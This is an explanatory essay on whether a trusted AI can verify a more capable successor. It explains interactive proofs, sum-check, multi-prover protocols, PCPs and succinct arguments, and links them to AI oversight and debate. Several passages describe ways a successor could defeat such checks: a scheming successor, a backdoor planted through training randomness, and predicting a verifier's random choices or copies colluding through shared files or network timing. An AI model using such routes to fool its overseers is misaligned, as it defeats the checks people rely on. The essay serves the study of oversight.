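# Can a weaker AI check a more capable successor? What the theory of verification shows

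## The claim that checking is easier than generating

Checking a piece of work often takes less effort than producing it. A Sudoku can take an hour to solve and a minute to check, and a mathematician can follow in a week a proof that took years to find. Computational complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require, has turned this observation into theorems about when a party with modest resources can rely on the work of a far stronger party that it does not trust. AI safety researchers have borrowed the idea to argue that people, or weaker AI systems, could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

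The argument matters most when an AI system that a company has good reason to trust has helped build a more capable successor and must judge whether that successor should take over its work, including building the next system. The trusted system would have to check work that, at its best, it could not have produced itself. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes a strategy that leads to this situation, in which people defer to AI systems that then do virtually all of the work of developing more capable and aligned successors and also make the strategic decisions. The strategy works only if those systems are not scheming (secretly working against the people who rely on them) and are aligned and effective enough at the tasks in question. Both conditions must be met again each time one system hands over to the next.

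Goal certification would require the existing system to establish that its successor will pursue the intended goals in every situation it may meet, including situations unlike any that anyone has tested. Whether theorems about checking apply to this task depends on what "weaker" and "checking" mean, and people use both words in several senses.

### Three ways to be weaker

A verifier may have less computing time than the party it checks. It can carry out any single step correctly, but it cannot carry out as many steps. Complexity theory studies this weakness. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) describes the standard model, in which the party being checked has unlimited computing power and the verifier is a machine with a source of random numbers and a strict limit on its running time.

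The verifier may also know less than the generator. Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, gives an example in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). An attacker who controls only the randomness in a model's training can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret input sets off. A reviewer who has never heard of this trick will approve the malicious training code, and extra hours of review may not help, because the reviewer does not know to check the source of randomness.

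A verifier can also lack skill, meaning that it knows what to check and has the time, but makes mistakes. Classical theory leaves this out because its verifier is an algorithm that executes every check exactly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) includes it by modeling the verifier as a person who may make mistakes when reviewing a language model's answer.

An AI system judging its successor will probably fall short in all three ways. A theorem that shows how to make up for a shortage of time may not help with the other two.

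### P, NP and coNP

Someone can factor 8051 by dividing it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on through the primes until the twenty-third, 83, divides it evenly, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8051 takes only one multiplication. The difference in effort grows quickly with the size of the number. Around 1980, Richard Brent and John Pollard used two hours of mainframe time to split the 78-digit number 2²⁵⁶ + 1 into two primes, even with a method far better than trying primes in order. Checking that their two numbers give the right product takes one long multiplication.

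Complexity theorists sort yes-or-no problems by how fast the work of solving them grows with the length of the input. In *The P versus NP Problem*, Stephen Cook (2022) informally describes P as the class of problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n³. Growth like 2ⁿ is too fast to qualify. NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" has a certificate, a short piece of evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Factoring is in NP when phrased as a yes-or-no question. For example, the answer to "Does 8051 have a factor between 2 and 89?" is yes, and 83 is the certificate. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for factoring large numbers on an ordinary computer, or proved that none exists.

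The definition of NP guarantees short evidence only for "yes" answers, so it may not help when the claim is that something does not exist, such as a satisfying assignment for a logical formula. A logical formula combines true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not", and a satisfying assignment is a choice of values that makes the formula true. If a formula with 300 variables has one, a list of 300 values proves it. If it has none, the obvious way to be sure is to try all 2³⁰⁰ combinations, which outnumber the atoms in the observable universe. The problem "does this formula have no satisfying assignment?" belongs to coNP, the class of problems in which every "no" answer has a short certificate. Nobody knows a kind of certificate for the "yes" answers that stays short for every formula.

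A logical proof that the formula is always false can serve as a long certificate, which a checker can go through one inference at a time. But no one can promise that the proof will be of manageable length. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*, a survey article in *Communications of the ACM*, points out that a guarantee of polynomial length would imply that NP equals coNP, which most theorists doubt. *Could We Have Felt Evidence For SDP ≠ P?* mentions one such certificate that is 13 gigabytes long. The same difficulty matters for checking a successor, because "there is no situation in which this system pursues the wrong goal" is also a claim that something does not exist, which one bad action would refute but no single good action would come close to proving.

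Multiplying seems easier than factoring, but no one has proved that any problem in NP is harder to solve than to check. Whether such a problem exists is the P versus NP question, and the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a $1 million prize for the answer (Scientific American, *The Most Important Unsolved Problem in Computer Science*). Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ. Scott Aaronson (2017), in *P ?= NP*, argues that this is a reasonable conjecture and explains why it has been so hard to prove. A proof would show that some exactly stated problems have hard cases whose solutions are easy to check, but not that a given real-world task is one of them. The question "does this system have the right goals?" is not yet an exactly stated problem.

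### Provers, verifiers and what a guarantee promises

The prover is the stronger, untrusted party that makes a claim and supplies the evidence. The verifier is the weaker, trusted party that accepts or rejects the claim. A good checking procedure must be complete, meaning that an honest prover can get a true claim accepted. It must also be sound, meaning that a prover can get a false claim accepted with at most a small, stated probability, however it cheats.

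Both are easy to see with 8051. If a factor in the right range exists, the prover can name it, and if none exists, no number it names in that range will divide 8051 evenly. The probability of error is zero. Chance matters when the verifier makes random checks, as in interactive proofs, where the two sides exchange several messages. Suppose an honest prover always passes a random check and a cheating prover passes half the time. The cheating prover then has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing twenty independent random checks.

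That arithmetic holds only if the checks are independent, and a lack of skill affects independence differently from a lack of time. A tired reviewer who overlooks a flaw on Monday may well overlook it on Tuesday for the same reason. Earlier work by Zhang and Sedoc on people who question language models assumed an idealised verifier and independent rounds. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* drops both assumptions, so it has to bound each kind of failure separately.

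Soundness matters more than completeness to a system judging its successor, because a soundness failure puts a bad successor in charge, while a completeness failure loses time by rejecting a good one. Soundness also has to hold against the cleverest cheat available, so doing well on ordinary, honest errors does not show that a verifier is sound.

### Three tasks with one name

"Verification" can mean checking a proof, checking an answer that comes without a proof, or checking the system that gives the answers. These tasks differ greatly in difficulty.

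Checking a proof is the most favourable case for the claim. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) studies programs that return, with every output, a certificate that proves the output correct. Its first example is a program that decides whether a graph (a set of points with lines between some of them) is bipartite, meaning that each point can be coloured red or blue so that every line joins a red point to a blue one. If the graph is bipartite, the program returns the colouring, and if not, it returns a closed loop with an odd number of lines. The colours would have to alternate around such a loop, so its starting point would need to be both red and blue. The user can check either certificate without knowing why every graph that is not bipartite contains an odd loop, and without understanding the program's method, which may be, in the paper's words, "beyond the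 competence of the user to understand".

A program that supplies certificates is very close to what one would want from a successor. McConnell and colleagues prove that every deterministic program has a version that supplies certificates (in a weak sense of the term) with no serious loss of speed. But their construction assumes a formal proof that the program is correct, which the existing system lacks for its successor. For many problems, nobody has yet found a natural certificate, and McConnell and colleagues call the search for one an art form.

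Without a certificate, the user has only an answer. A conventional program for the same problem prints "yes" or "no", and McConnell and colleagues doubt that the user learns anything about the graph from this. Some answers, such as a completed Sudoku, serve as their own certificate. With others, the checker ends up redoing the work. A little extra output can prevent this, as sorting a list of numbers shows. The checker must confirm that the sorted list is in order, which takes a single pass, and that it contains the same numbers as the original, which is about as hard as sorting. If the program also reports each number's position in the original list, the second check takes a single pass too.

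Checking the system means establishing that it will behave correctly on every input. Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can do this for all programs, even when the only requirement is that the program eventually stops. People can still prove particular programs correct, but it takes a lot of work. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* cites a 1,000-line compiler optimisation whose proof ran to 10,000 lines and took an expert more than a year. Testing takes less work but covers only the cases tested. Certificates avoid the problem by validating only the runs that actually happen.

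The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a related distinction in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* between verification that focuses on an output and verification that focuses on the process that produced it. His example, in *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* (2025), is a textbook on string theory. One can check it by learning string theory and reading the book, or by looking into the professors who wrote it and the peer review it went through. Most real evaluation mixes the two, and a reader who cannot follow the physics has to rely on the authors' record.

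When an AI system checks its successor, the timing matters a lot. If the existing system kept running alongside the successor, it could require a certificate with each important action and block any action whose certificate failed, without ever judging the successor as a whole. After a full handover it can no longer do this, so it has to judge the whole system beforehand, including how it will behave in the future.

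### How the slogan entered AI

Leike's 2022 essay gave five reasons for optimism about OpenAI's plan to build an AI system that does alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and to have people evaluate its work. One reason was that "evaluation is easier than generation", a claim he repeated in an interview with 80,000 Hours. According to *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, automating safety research has become the main plan of many AI companies. The essay also acknowledges that grading might be only slightly easier than generating.

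Leike supports the principle with the belief that P and NP differ and with examples from sport, smartphones, hiring and academic review. His best numbers come from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. A paper there takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review, yet separate committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. That is modestly better than chance, since two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree about 62% of the time. Agreement is also a much weaker property than soundness, because two committees can miss the same flaw, and few authors deliberately plant flaws that reviewers will miss.

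Leike concedes much of this. He says that his examples do not prove the principle for alignment research, and that work designed to deceive may be far harder to evaluate. He adds that if reviewers dare not run suspect code, rewriting it from scratch might be easier than finding what is hidden in it. John Wentworth, in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, goes further and rejects the general principle, which he attributes to fellow researcher Paul Christiano.

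Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, gave the idea its best-known form in machine learning. His "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five properties that make a task suitable:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- checking a solution takes seconds;
- many solutions can go through the check at once;
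- the result of the check tracks the quality of the solution closely;
- solutions can be ranked by how good they are, beyond pass or fail.

Finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven unit hexagons is a problem with all five properties. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that quickly guesses and checks solutions, made progress on problems like it.

Wei acknowledges that checking is not always easier than generating. Confirming the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, and a new diet takes a minute to propose and years to test. He also points out that preparation can make checking easier. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a good set of tests does much the same for code. But an answer key provides knowledge that someone must already have, and nobody has a key for the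 goals of a system more capable than any before it.

The law is about training, so it is of limited use for checking a successor. A training signal is useful if it tracks quality closely across many attempts. Soundness is a stricter requirement, because a single successful cheat violates it. If Wei is right, training will also improve a successor fastest on tasks with quick, objective checks. That is some cause for worry, because there is no such check for whether a successor has the right goals in untested situations.

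Carlsmith's 2025 talk similarly sorts research by how hard it is to evaluate. The easiest is research where a number either goes up or does not. Ordinary science, with its experiments and predictions, is harder. The hardest is what he calls conceptual research, where the evaluator can only think about an argument and decide whether it is any good. He puts the overall case that a new AI system is safe in this group, though he notes that rocket engineers and nuclear safety experts extend what they have learned to untested conditions without doing much philosophy. He also distinguishes automating research from handing over to a successor. People who delegate research can still inspect each result and, as Leike recommends, throw out what they cannot rigorously evaluate. They are checking answers, with or without proofs. People who hand over to a successor must judge the system itself, and it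 takes further argument to show that success at checking answers extends to this task. Anyone who cites a theorem or an experiment in favour of such a handover therefore has to say whether it applies to checking a proof, checking an answer that comes without one, or checking the system that gives the answers.

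## Theorems in which a weak verifier checks a far stronger prover

Claims that something does not exist, such as "this successor never pursues the wrong goal", often have no known short certificate. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes an example from route planning. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden, and anyone with the same map data could add up its length. Researchers needed another fourteen months and the equivalent of about 85 years on one computer to show that no round trip was shorter.

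Around 1990, complexity theorists discovered that a verifier with little time can check claims like this if it questions the prover instead of reading a fixed document. The verifier chooses its questions at random, and a prover that starts from a false claim will almost certainly end up making a statement that the verifier can tell is false. The main tool is the sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published in 1990.

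### The sum-check protocol

In this protocol the prover claims to know the total of a polynomial over all the ways of setting its variables to 0 or 1. For example, g(a, b, c) = 2a³ + ac + bc has three variables, which gives eight settings. The term 2a³ contributes 2 in each of the four settings with a = 1, and ac and bc each contribute 1 in two settings, so the total is 8 + 2 + 2 = 12. Each further variable doubles the number of settings. With 100 variables there would be about 10³⁰ values, far too many for the verifier to add up itself.

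Both sides calculate with the whole numbers from 0 to 100 and keep only the remainder after dividing by 101, so 100 + 3 gives 2. Because 101 is prime, they can also divide by any number except 0. Mathematicians call such a system a field, and the usual facts about the roots of polynomials hold in it.

The prover claims that the total is 12. To support the claim, it leaves a as a variable, adds up g over the four settings of b and c, and sends the result, 8a³ + 2a + 1. If this polynomial is right, its value at a = 0 is the total of the four terms with a = 0, and its value at a = 1 is the total of the other four. The verifier therefore checks that these two values, 1 and 11, add up to 12.

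Many wrong polynomials would pass the same test, so the verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 3, and asks the prover to show that the polynomial is right there. Its value at 3 is 223, which leaves a remainder of 21 when divided by 101. The prover must now show that g(3, b, c), summed over the four settings of b and c, comes to 21. This is the same kind of claim as before, with one fewer variable, and the prover and verifier repeat the process for b and then c.

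| Round | Prover's message | Verifier's check | Random point | Value the prover must defend next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8a³ + 2a + 1 | 1 + 11 = 12 | a = 3 | 21 |
| 2 | b + 10 | 10 + 11 = 21 | b = 7 | 17 |
| 3 | 10c + 54 | 54 + 64 = 118, which leaves 17 | c = 20 | 52 |

After the third round no variables remain. The prover's last claim is that g(3, 7, 20) equals 52. The verifier checks this by putting the numbers into the formula, which gives 54 + 60 + 140 = 254, or 52 modulo 101.

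Now suppose the prover falsely claims a total of 13. It cannot send the true polynomial, 8a³ + 2a + 1, because the values at 0 and 1 add up to 12 and the verifier would reject at once. It has to send a different polynomial of degree at most 3, since the verifier rejects anything higher. The polynomial 8a³ + 3a + 1 passes the first check, since 1 + 12 = 13, but it agrees with the true polynomial only at a = 0. If the verifier picks 3, the false polynomial gives 24 where the true sum is 21, so the prover must defend another false claim.

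A prover can cheat slightly more effectively by adding 37(a − 2)(a − 3)(a − 4) to the true polynomial. The values at 0 and 1 again add up to 13, and the false polynomial now agrees with the true one at 2, 3 and 4. Three points of agreement is the maximum, because the difference between two distinct polynomials of degree at most 3 is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most 3, which has at most three zeros. The first random choice therefore lands on a point of agreement with probability at most 3/101. In the second and third rounds the polynomials are straight lines, and two different lines agree at one point at most, which adds at most 1/101 for each round. If none of the three choices lands on a point of agreement, the prover's last claim is false, and the verifier detects this when it evaluates g. A false total therefore survives with probability at most 5/101, or about 5%.

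The verifier can make the probability arbitrarily small by choosing a larger prime. Replacing 101 with 2⁶¹ − 1 lowers it to about two in a billion billion. The prime must also be larger than every total the prover might claim, because a false total of 113 also leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 101.

The bound holds for a prover of any power because it comes from counting the points at which two polynomials can agree, and greater intelligence does not change that count. The verifier does not need to know what tricks the prover might try, unlike the reviewer in Leike's backdoor example, who had to know where to look. But the verifier must choose each random point after receiving the polynomial, and the prover must not be able to predict the choice. A prover that knew the first point would be 3 could send the cleverer polynomial and go undetected. An AI system that used sum-check on its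 successor would lose the guarantee if the successor could predict the points.

### From logic to polynomials

Sum-check applies to polynomials, and arithmetisation extends it to logic by translating formulas into polynomials. True becomes 1, false becomes 0, "x and y" becomes xy, "not x" becomes 1 − x, and "x or y" becomes x + y − xy. The formula "(x or y) and (not x or z)" therefore becomes (x + y − xy)(1 − x + xz). When the variables are all 0 or 1, this product is 1 if the formula is true and 0 if it is false. Its sum over all eight settings is therefore the number of satisfying assignments, in this case 4.

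A formula has no satisfying assignment exactly when the total is 0, so a prover can show in 300 rounds of sum-check that a formula with 300 variables has none. Besides its values at 0 and 1, the polynomial has values at numbers such as 3, 7 and 20, which mean nothing in logic. A prover that lies about the total has to lie at nearly all of those other points too, so the verifier will almost certainly catch it by asking about a random one.

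Deciding whether a player can force a win in a game of n moves seems harder still. White can force a win if White has a first move such that, for every reply by Black, White has a second move, and so on until White wins. A computer can check this by playing out one line at a time and reusing the same memory, although this may take astronomically long. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains NP and coNP. Most theorists think it contains much more, but nobody has proved even that PSPACE differs from P.

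To arithmetise a statement about such a game, one replaces "for every x" with the product of the polynomial's values at x = 0 and x = 1, and "there is an x" with the expression for "or" applied to the same two values. Each step can double the degree in the other variables, so after 50 steps the degree could reach 2⁵⁰, and the prover's first message would be too long for the verifier to read. To prevent this, the protocol replaces every power of a variable with the variable itself after each "for every" and "there is". This changes no value at 0 or 1, because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1. The protocol also adds short rounds in which the prover shows that it made each replacement correctly. The degree then stays low, and the whole exchange takes about n² rounds.

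This is a simplified version of the protocol with which Adi Shamir proved that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems for which a polynomial-time verifier can check the answer by questioning one prover of unlimited power. The equation also means that no problem outside PSPACE has an interactive proof with a single prover. This is because a computer with polynomial memory could go through every possible conversation, one after another, and calculate the best chance that any prover has of being accepted.

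Interactive proofs get their power from combining interaction with randomness. If the verifier made no random choices, the prover could predict every question and write out the whole conversation in advance. The transcript would then be an ordinary certificate, and the verifier could check only claims in NP.

Shamir's theorem (IP = PSPACE) implies that a short conversation could have convinced a verifier that Helsgaun's route was the best. But the prover would have to know the values of sums with exponentially many terms. The researchers who proved this route was the best needed only 85 years of computing because they did not have to examine every route separately, and nobody knows a comparable shortcut for the sums. The theorem guarantees that a convincing conversation exists, but not that any real machine could supply the prover's answers.

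### Two provers in separate rooms

A single prover receives every question, so it can make each answer consistent with its earlier ones. In 1988, Michael Ben-Or, Shafi Goldwasser, Joe Kilian and Avi Wigderson proposed questioning two or more provers that cannot communicate. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) defines this condition to mean that the provers may agree on a strategy beforehand, but once the questions start, each prover's answers can depend only on the claim, that strategy and its own exchange with the verifier.

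Suppose two provers claim to have a proof too long for the verifier to read. The verifier has a test that looks at three places in the proof. It asks the first prover what is written in all three places and the second prover what is written in one of them, picked at random. The second prover does not know the other two places, so its answer can depend only on the place it is asked about, as if it were reading from a fixed document.

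Suppose that when the claim is false, the test would reject any fixed document at least half the time. When the test would reject, the first prover can pass only by giving an answer that differs from the document in at least one of the three places. There is a one-in-three chance that the verifier asked the second prover about that place, so it catches the pair with probability at least 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. Repeating the test forty times with new random choices reduces the chance that the provers cheat successfully to below one in a thousand.

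In 1990 László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund proved that MIP = NEXP. MIP is the class of problems that a polynomial-time verifier can check by questioning several provers kept separate from one another. NEXP is like NP except that the certificates may be exponentially long. For an input of length 100, a certificate could have 2¹⁰⁰ symbols, too many for anyone to store. Yet the verifier can find out whether a valid certificate exists by exchanging short messages with two provers that claim to know one.

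The theorem gives firmer support than NP can to the claim that checking is easier than solving. Nobody has proved that P and NP differ, but theorists have proved that some problems in NEXP have no polynomial-time algorithm, at least if the algorithm makes no random choices.

The two provers do not have to be honest or compete with each other. They could be two copies of the same successor, as long as the copies could not communicate during the questioning. Whoever runs the copies would have to prevent this, which could be difficult with capable systems, since a shared file or a signal in the timing of network traffic would be enough to break the guarantee.

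### Proofs that a verifier can spot-check

Spot checks are unreliable for ordinary proofs, because one wrong line can ruin a proof of a thousand pages and a reader who samples a few lines will almost certainly miss it. In 1992, Sanjeev Arora and Shmuel Safra, and then Arora, Lund, Rajeev Motwani, Madhu Sudan and Mario Szegedy, proved the PCP ("probabilistically checkable proof") theorem, which makes spot checks reliable for every problem in NP. The prover writes its proof in a special format, and the verifier reads a constant number of bits from random places in it, however long the proof is. A correct proof of a true claim always passes. If the claim is false, anything the prover writes fails each independent check with probability at least 1/2.

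The format uses the same fact about polynomials as sum-check. Suppose part of a proof consists of four numbers. Exactly one polynomial of degree at most 3 takes those four values at 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the prover writes down its values at all 101 points of the field. If the prover changes even one of the four numbers, it has to use a different polynomial, which agrees with the first at no more than three points, so the two tables of values differ in at least 98 of 101 places. A verifier that compared the tables at one random place would see a difference with probability at least 97%.

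The verifier has no correct table for comparison, so it first samples a few points to check that nearly all the entries come from a single low-degree polynomial. It can then use a version of sum-check to test whether the encoded numbers form a valid proof. With these tests alone, the verifier would still have to read more bits as the proof grew longer. Arora and his co-authors reduced the number of bits to a constant by applying the method again, this time to the verifier's own calculation. The prover adds further encoded proofs that the first set of checks would succeed, and the verifier spot-checks those instead.

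Someone could in principle convert the 13-gigabyte certificate from the previous section into the PCP format, and a verifier could then check it by reading only a few of its bits. The verifier would still have to read the logical formula that the certificate is about, and the PCP version would be longer than the original.

### Checking a calculation without repeating it

The theorems so far set no limit on the prover's power, but AI systems, however powerful, are limited, so the prover's work may be impossible for them in practice. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) studies "doubly-efficient" proofs, in which the prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier runs much faster. Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum designed an influential protocol of this type. It suits a customer who pays a company to run a long calculation and wants to check the result without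 rerunning it.

The protocol treats the calculation as a circuit, a stack of layers in which each addition or multiplication takes its two inputs from the layer below. The prover claims a value for the output at the top. Sum-check reduces this to a claim about one random point in the layer below, then to one about the layer below that, and so on down to the original input, which the verifier already has.

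A small circuit with inputs 3, 5, 2 and 4 shows how this works. The lower layer multiplies 3 by 5 and 2 by 4 to get 15 and 8, and the top layer adds these to get 23. The prover claims an output of 23 and sends the straight line 15 − 7t, which passes through 15 at t = 0 and 8 at t = 1. The verifier checks that 15 + 8 = 23 and picks a random point, t = 10. The line's value there is −55, which equals 46 in the field of 101 elements. The verifier now has to check one number instead of two products.

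It must next connect 46 with the inputs. The line's value at t = 10 is −9 times the first product plus 10 times the second. At u = 0 and u = 1, the line 19u − 9 gives the weights −9 and 10, the line 3 − u gives 3 and 2, and the line 5 − u gives 5 and 4. So the prover has to show, by a sum-check with one variable, that the sum of (19u − 9)(3 − u)(5 − u) over u = 0 and u = 1 is 46.

The prover multiplies out the brackets and sends 19u³ + 41u² + 54u + 67. Modulo 101, the polynomial's values at 0 and 1 are 67 and 80, which add up to 147, or 46 modulo 101, as they should. The verifier picks u = 6, where the polynomial gives 12. It then computes the same value from the inputs as 105 × (−3) × (−1) = 315, which is also 12 modulo 101, and accepts without having multiplied 3 by 5 or 2 by 4.

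On a circuit this small, the protocol takes much more work than the calculation. It saves the verifier work when the circuit has many wide layers. A layer with a million operations adds only a few dozen short rounds, because twenty binary digits are enough to number a million items. The verifier reads the input only once, at the end. Apart from logarithmic factors, its running time grows with the length of the input plus the number of layers, so it is nearly linear in the input length when the layers are few by comparison. The honest prover's running time is polynomial in the size of the circuit.

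The verifier saves little work if every step of a calculation depends on the step before, because the circuit then has about as many layers as steps. A later protocol by Omer Reingold, Guy Rothblum and Ron Rothblum can handle long chains of steps if the calculation uses little memory. The verifier also has to know how the circuit is wired. A regular pattern has a short description, but Guan and colleagues point out that the verifier must first read the whole circuit if it is irregular. It can do this once and reuse the result for many inputs.

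### Arguments that are sound only against limited provers

In a probabilistically checkable proof, the prover must fix the text before the verifier chooses where to look. If the prover keeps the text to itself and only answers questions about it, it can invent each answer to suit the question. Sending the verifier the whole text would prevent this, but the text may be enormous.

Joe Kilian solved this problem in 1992 with a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of, say, 256 bits. The function must be collision-resistant, meaning nobody can feasibly find two files that produce the same string. The prover hashes the entries of its proof in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one string is left, which it sends to the verifier. The verifier names the entries it wants to see only after it receives this string. The prover then reveals those entries,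 along with the hashes that link each one to the final string. For a proof with a million entries, this takes about twenty hashes per revealed entry. The verifier recalculates the links and compares the result with the string it received. To change an entry after hearing the questions, the prover would have to find a collision.

Silvio Micali then removed the conversation between prover and verifier. In his version, the prover hashes its own message to determine which places to reveal. It cannot choose the hash function's output, so the places are about as unpredictable as if a verifier had picked them. The result is one short document, called a succinct non-interactive argument, that anyone can check later. Blockchains already use such arguments. In tests by Guan and colleagues, a recent system called Flock took 19.8 seconds on one processor core to prove that about a million runs of a standard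 hashing step were correct.

Without a live verifier, though, the prover can privately alter its message, see which places the hash function now selects, and try again until the selection favors it. A prover that faces a live verifier gets one attempt per conversation, and Guan and colleagues consider an error probability of about 2⁻⁴⁰, or one in a trillion, small enough in that case. Flock's default setting is instead meant to make a cheating prover do about 2¹²⁸ units of work.

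In an "argument", soundness depends on the prover's limits. Collisions must exist, because there are more possible files than 256-bit strings, and a prover that could find them could show the verifier whichever entry it wanted. Chen and colleagues distinguish statistical soundness, which holds against cheats with unlimited computing power, from computational soundness, which holds only against cheats that run in polynomial time. Kilian's and Micali's systems are only computationally sound. The sum-check bound is the same for every prover, but we can trust a succinct argument only as far as we trust that the prover cannot solve a certain hard problem. People believe this largely because human experts have tried to solve the problem and failed, which is weaker evidence about a system that is better at mathematics than they are.

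### Claims that AI has weakened some assumptions

Late in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each claimed to have refuted one such belief, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which complexity theorists have used since 1999 to argue that many problems are hard. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (2026) explains that the hypothesis concerns lists of rules that each mention at most three of n true-or-false variables. According to the hypothesis, no method for finding an assignment that satisfies every rule is fundamentally faster than trying all 2ⁿ, and the time must grow at least as fast as 2ᶜⁿ for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI's preprint describes an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows like n log log n / √(log n), which is eventually smaller than any fixed fraction of n.

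The evidence for the claim is good but incomplete. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reported that, according to OpenAI, one of its models found the proof on 16 October and the company verified it the next day with Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis, agreed to examine the proof with Ryan Williams, but warned that their involvement was not a certification. Lance Fortnow, one of the inventors of sum-check, wrote in the Computational Complexity blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that he had not verified the proof but that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was "toast". He noted that the Lean proof covers a slightly weaker bound than the paper does. Guan and colleagues still describe the results as under review.

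Building on the first claim, researchers in Bochum claim in a preprint to have a faster algorithm for the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem. Much of today's encryption and some succinct arguments rely on this problem being hard. According to Root.cz's *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, the preprint has not been peer reviewed and gives no concrete estimate of the computation needed to break P-256, a widely used curve, and nobody has publicly recovered a private key.

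Anthropic also announced a quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems, which involve grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers had chosen these problems because they seemed safe from quantum computers. Independent cryptographers concluded in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that, against current standards, the attack would need vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are already far from practical. Anthropic reported no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system.

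None of these claims involves finding collisions in a hash function, so Kilian's construction stands for now. The claimed speed-ups also concern very large problems. With base-2 logarithms, and ignoring the constant factor in OpenAI's exponent, the new exponent is no smaller than n at n = 65,536 and is still about two thirds of n at n = 2¹⁰⁰. The refutation would not settle P versus NP either, because the new algorithm is still far slower than polynomial time. Sum-check, IP = PSPACE, MIP = NEXP and the PCP theorem do not depend on any of these assumptions. Guan and colleagues question whether it is prudent to base AI oversight on cryptographic assumptions while AI is putting those assumptions under increasing scrutiny. Their caution seems right for judging a successor, at least wherever a protocol that is sound against every prover can do the same job.

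### What the theorems presuppose

All these protocols start from an exactly stated claim. The sum-check verifier finishes by putting three numbers into the formula for g, and without the formula it could not catch a lie. OpenAI's refutation is exact enough for Lean to check every step of its formal proof. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses what theorists mean by the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is one reason specialists still need to read it. Nobody has written a formal statement of the claim "this successor will pursue the intended goals".

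The verifier also needs a written description of the computation behind the claim. Chen and colleagues point out that the classical results assume a precisely defined computation, and that the guarantees do not automatically carry over when the computation relies on human judgement or an outside database. A successor's neural network is precisely defined, because it consists of layers of arithmetic with known numbers. A prover could therefore use a protocol for delegated computation to show that the network produces a particular output from a particular input.

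One can even state some claims about all inputs exactly. Suppose a quick test could tell whether an output serves the intended goals. Then "for every input of up to a million bits, the network's output passes the test" would be a coNP claim, and IP = PSPACE would guarantee an interactive proof of it whenever it was true. So the theorems apply to claims about untested situations, provided that the inputs have a maximum length and someone can write the test, which would mean putting the intended goals into a formula.

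Even with such a test, the prover would have to produce the proof. In the sum-check protocol, it would need totals over about 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ inputs, which no physical computer could add up one by one. The protocols with efficient provers avoid such totals because they prove only that one calculation gave a certain result. Completeness covers only honest provers that can do the required work, so a successor with exactly the right goals might be unable to prove that it has them. The verifier would then have to reject it, and could not tell from the rejection whether the successor's goals were right or wrong.

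## Debate as a way to check work that rests on judgement

Nobody has written the intended goals as a formula, but people can often tell whether a particular output serves those goals. The judgement of a person, or of an AI system that people already trust, could therefore be used in place of a formal test. Complexity theorists model such a judge as an oracle, a function that anyone can query but nobody can look inside. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), everyone involved can ask the oracle yes-or-no questions, and the aim is to solve hard problems with as few questions as possible.

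### Why sum-check fails with a human judge

The sum-check verifier's last step was to evaluate a polynomial at a point such as (3, 7, 20), which it could do because it had the formula. Suppose the last step is instead to ask a judge whether a contract clause, written as a string of 0s and 1s, is fair. The judge can answer for any real clause but not for (3, 7, 20), because those numbers don't encode a clause.

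Extending the judge's answers to other numbers requires knowing every answer. Suppose there are four possible clauses, 00, 01, 10 and 11, and the judge considers only 01 and 10 fair. The simplest polynomial that equals 1 for the fair clauses and 0 for the others is x + y − 2xy, where x and y are the two bits. At the point (3, 7) it equals −32. If the judge's answer about any one of the four clauses were different, this number would be different too. The verifier therefore cannot confirm −32 without asking about every clause, which would take 2¹⁰⁰ questions for clauses of 100 bits.

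A theorem relativizes if it still holds when every party can query the same oracle, for any choice of oracle. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that neither IP = PSPACE nor the PCP theorem relativizes. With a randomly chosen oracle, a single prover almost certainly cannot convince the verifier of everything in PSPACE.

The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has concluded from this, as a heuristic, that a result about interactive proofs must relativize to be relevant to AI safety. The heuristic has an exception when a verifier stronger than a human judge is available, because other techniques may then work.

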